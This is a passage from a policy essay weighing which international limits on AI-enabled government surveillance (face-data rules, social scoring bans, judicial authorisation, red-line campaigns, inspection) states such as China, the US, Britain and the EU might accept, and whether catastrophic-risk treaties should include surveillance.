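Limits on companies' biometric data already have support in both the European Union and China. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues note that in November 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, banned 100 apps for failing to meet privacy standards. The United States is less consistent. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting face data, but Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law.

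The same limit would affect the two governments differently. American agencies buy much of their data, and a broker can't sell them records that it never collected. Chinese police can require many businesses to hand over records, so a rule against selling face data would restrict them very little.

Security and accuracy standards appeal to police as well as to their critics, because police don't want software that leaks data or identifies the wrong person. Poorer countries might also welcome help with testing. In the consultations before the UN's Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. An offer of laboratories and training might therefore win more support than an appeal to rights.

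Laboratories can compare software from politically opposed states. The US standards agency NIST has tested face-matching programs from Chinese companies alongside American ones for years. But laboratory tests can't show which match threshold a police force uses on the street, or whom it puts on the watchlist. Someone worried about governments entrenching their power might oppose accuracy standards altogether, because more accurate software would also make it easier to find dissidents.

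China could probably accept a ban on general citizen scoring, in which each person has one score that affects many parts of life. It has no such national score, and the central government has already restricted local ones. A few cities might have to change their schemes, but court blacklists and police risk scores could continue because each has a narrower purpose. A government could hardly hide a general score, since clerks and landlords would need to know people's scores for the system to affect daily life.

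A ban on something that hardly anyone does can still be useful. In 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind soldiers, before armies depended on them. General social scoring would likewise be much easier to ban now than after a large country had built its welfare system around it.

A ban on mass surveillance of other countries' populations wouldn't weaken any government's control at home, and China has proposed one. But the major powers gain a great deal from foreign intelligence, and interception leaves few traces, so each would expect to gain by cheating and the ban would be unstable. In 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had paid for, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. A rule against back doors in exported camera systems would be more practical, because buyers could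 inspect the equipment and monitor what it sends.

Prior authorisation means someone outside the police must approve a search or scan before it happens. Redress means people can challenge it afterwards and, if they win, get compensation or have their data erased. Together these would probably do more than any other limit that a sizeable group of states might accept. The EU already requires independent approval for live scanning by police, but Britain's plans don't mention a judge, and Chinese police largely authorise their own searches and scans.

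A government could comply on paper by creating a tribunal that approved every request. Approval rates alone wouldn't prove that the tribunal was a formality, so outsiders would learn more from whether anyone had won a court case against the police, as Ed Bridges did in Britain.

A strict ban on monitoring everyone in a place would end London's live face scanning and America's number-plate networks as well as China's mass surveillance, so all three governments would probably refuse it. Violations would also be hard to detect. Journalists learned a lot about China's cameras from public tenders, but a camera looks the same after a software update that lets it recognise faces, and no government is likely to let foreign inspectors search its police databases to check how its cameras are used.

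### When governments accept limits on themselves

States tend to be less willing to accept those of these seven limits that take away more of their power over their own people. National laws show a similar pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies 127 provisions that prohibit some use, capability or outcome of AI. Only 12 concern surveillance, and at least eight of those are in the EU's AI Act. The study excludes the United States and China, and it misses many ordinary privacy laws because it covers only provisions relevant to general-purpose AI.

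Governments sometimes restrict themselves, and the EU is the clearest example. Its governments accepted restrictions on their own police that go well beyond anything in China or Britain, though they kept an exemption for national security. They already had to answer to independent courts, so the new limits changed less for them than they would for a government that answers to nobody. The EU's example doesn't show that China would accept the same rules.

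China is a different counterexample. Its central government limited the state's power over citizens, partly for its own benefit, when it restricted local social credit penalties. National leaders may also welcome severe punishments for officers who sell footage, because these help them control officials far from the capital.

Proposing rules against corruption, data leaks and improvised local penalties could be the most promising way for foreign negotiators to get an authoritarian government to accept limits on its police. Such rules protect citizens from many everyday abuses. But they would also make the central government's own surveillance better organised, and they would not protect anyone whom national leaders wanted to find.

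Some limits fail even though they would take little domestic power away from governments. States spy on one another's populations because the information is valuable, and American privacy bills face opposition from companies that profit from data. Governments will probably accept limits on people they already want to control, such as companies or junior officials, and resist limits on anything they find useful themselves.

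### The proposals for red lines

Since 2025, civil society groups have campaigned for international "red lines", or bans on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The best-known appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, was launched at the UN in September 2025 and asks governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations support it, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

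The campaign gives a ban on mass surveillance and social scoring as one example of a red line, but it doesn't endorse any specific line. This makes it easier to sign, so a Chinese signature is weak evidence of support for limits on surveillance. The campaign's workshops later converged on six subjects that did not include surveillance: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

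This omission follows from how the campaign defines its goal. It describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and states agree much less about surveillance than about pandemics. But Schwab and colleagues found that the EU's surveillance bans belong to the largest group of binding AI prohibitions in their sample. They found only one prohibition on helping people build weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive hacking capability. Governments therefore seem most willing to discuss subjects on which they have passed less law than on surveillance, although most of the surveillance law comes from the EU alone.

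Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for red lines on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. The organisation says there is already "broad agreement" on these among governments, technologists, civil society and faith leaders, and that red lines would only apply existing human rights law.

Both claims go too far. The EU allows software that predicts where crime will occur, Britain is expanding live scanning, and China uses all kinds of surveillance that the proposal would probably ban. Human rights law also lets a government argue that a particular measure is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Under a red line, governments could no longer make that argument for a whole category of surveillance. That may be justified, since the government usually controls the evidence about whether its measures are necessary, but it would be a significant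 new restriction.

The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written by five coalitions after the Geneva Dialogue, proposes "prohibitions or moratoria" on a list of uses. Some governments might accept a moratorium more readily than a ban because it is temporary, and they could resume scanning once they had enacted safeguards. The coalitions would ban social scoring only when it leads to worse treatment, which would allow schemes that only give rewards. They put no similar condition on biometric mass surveillance.

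Campaigners still need to define what they want to ban. On 8 July, 180 people, 19 of them government representatives, attended a meeting in Geneva that included a session on red lines. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), participants stressed the need for a shared understanding of what a red line is. They also thought that scale could make a use unacceptable. This criterion is helpful for surveillance because the same software may be used to search one recording for one suspect or to keep a permanent record of everyone's movements.

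*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests that negotiators write a definition by first agreeing on something clearly acceptable and something clearly unacceptable, then using individual cases to narrow the gap. For facial recognition, they might start by allowing a one-hour scan for a known kidnapper and banning a permanent network that names and records everyone who passes. Croydon's cameras would fall in between, because police scanned everyone but ran the system only occasionally and didn't keep unmatched faces.

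The same article distinguishes bans on certain uses of AI from requirements for how AI systems behave. Under the second approach, developers would have to build AI agents that refuse to track a user's neighbours or monitor a public street, whoever asks. This could stop some stalkers and police forces with little technical skill. It would do little against a state that trained its own models, or against most face-matching cameras, which don't rely on such agents.

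A treaty that required AI companies to limit how governments use their products would also conflict with American policy. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly impose such limits on the government.

Enforcement is the least developed part of these proposals. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Existing national bans offer little to build on. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues studied, 56% don't specify who would notice a breach, and only about eight name a monitor other than the organisation they regulate. Absolute bans, the kind closest to a red line, are especially weak in this respect, as 27 of 39 have no stated way of detecting a breach.

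Inspectors would also find surveillance harder to check than AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers states that might spend billions of dollars evading checks. Even these states would need many specialised chips to train a very large model, usually in buildings that outsiders can find. A face-matching program, by contrast, can run on a small computer inside a camera, and inspectors would need access to police records to learn how officers use it.

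Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities at the Geneva Dialogue, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. The campaign had hoped the meeting would produce a list of clear and verifiable red lines, but the four areas of convergence published by UN ODET don't include any. A binding ban on mass surveillance looks very unlikely by the end-of-2026 deadline, which is less than a month away.

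### Should talks on catastrophic risk include surveillance?

The campaigns' disagreement about strategy shows mostly in which subjects they list. The Global Call lists six subjects and leaves out surveillance, while the five coalitions list biometric mass surveillance alongside AI that helps people make biological or nuclear weapons.

The case for leaving surveillance out of international agreements starts with the dangers rival governments share. An engineered disease would kill people in both Beijing and Washington, and neither government would want to lose control of a powerful AI system. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggest that avoiding threats to safety and security may be "an easier starting point" for cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this narrow approach in a draft treaty about a single danger,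 AI far more capable than humans.

On this view, a clause on domestic surveillance would turn a negotiation about survival into one about the Communist Party's right to rule. Chinese negotiators could walk away and turn instead to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish. American negotiators might object to the clause too. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit nuclear missiles is a good precedent for separating the issues. The Soviet government was jailing dissidents at the time, and waiting for it to stop would have left both countries in greater danger.

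The best objection is that this approach assumes surveillance is a lesser problem that can wait. If Ord and Amodei are right that AI could make tyranny permanent, negotiators would be leaving out one of the catastrophes they met to prevent. Waiting could also make that danger harder to remove, because a government that has finished building its surveillance system has less reason to negotiate limits on it and fewer opponents able to demand them.

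People who want surveillance counted as an AI risk argue that governments otherwise define risk in a way that excuses their own conduct. An official list of dangers will readily include terrorists, criminals, reckless companies and machines that escape control, but seldom the government that wrote it. Once such a list becomes the accepted meaning of "AI safety", researchers and funders may follow it, and a state could look responsible about AI while using AI to find its critics.

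They can also point out that a treaty against other catastrophes might itself increase surveillance. Governments would need some way to find secret laboratories or hidden AI projects, and Bostrom's argument shows how easily this could expand into monitoring everyone. If negotiators refused to discuss surveillance, their treaty would require monitoring with no agreed limit.

This side also has a historical example, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Soviet Union accepted promises on human rights as part of this wider agreement on European security, mainly to gain recognition of the borders drawn after the Second World War. The promises gave dissidents little immediate protection, and the Soviet authorities jailed many of them. But dissidents in Moscow and Prague used the text, which their own governments had signed, to hold those governments to account.

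The main weakness of this position is that it could lose a useful agreement over a promise that has no effect. China has already accepted UNESCO's rejection of mass surveillance without dismantling its cameras, and it might sign another vague promise. If negotiators insisted on something stricter, they could lose the whole agreement, leaving people under surveillance no freer and with less protection from a pandemic. The Soviet Union got something it badly wanted in return at Helsinki, but it isn't obvious what other countries could offer China for real limits on its police.

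Let *p* be the chance of reaching an agreement without a surveillance clause and *q* the lower chance with one. If there is no other way to get the clause, including it is worth the risk only if its value is more than *p*/*q* − 1 times the value of the rest of the agreement. If the chance fell from 30% to 20%, for example, the clause would have to do more than half as much good as everything else in the agreement combined. A strict limit on political surveillance might meet that standard, but a repeat of the UNESCO sentence would not.

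Nobody knows the real values of *p* and *q*, but the calculation favours separate talks on how governments monitor their own people, at least while China would accept only a vague clause. That doesn't justify leaving surveillance out of a treaty on engineered diseases or dangerous AI entirely. Such a treaty could restrict its inspectors to laboratories, data centres and suppliers, and forbid them to collect information about the general population. China and the United States could both support that limit, because neither wants foreign inspectors watching its citizens. The limit would keep the treaty from becoming a reason to install more police cameras, though it wouldn't remove any existing ones.
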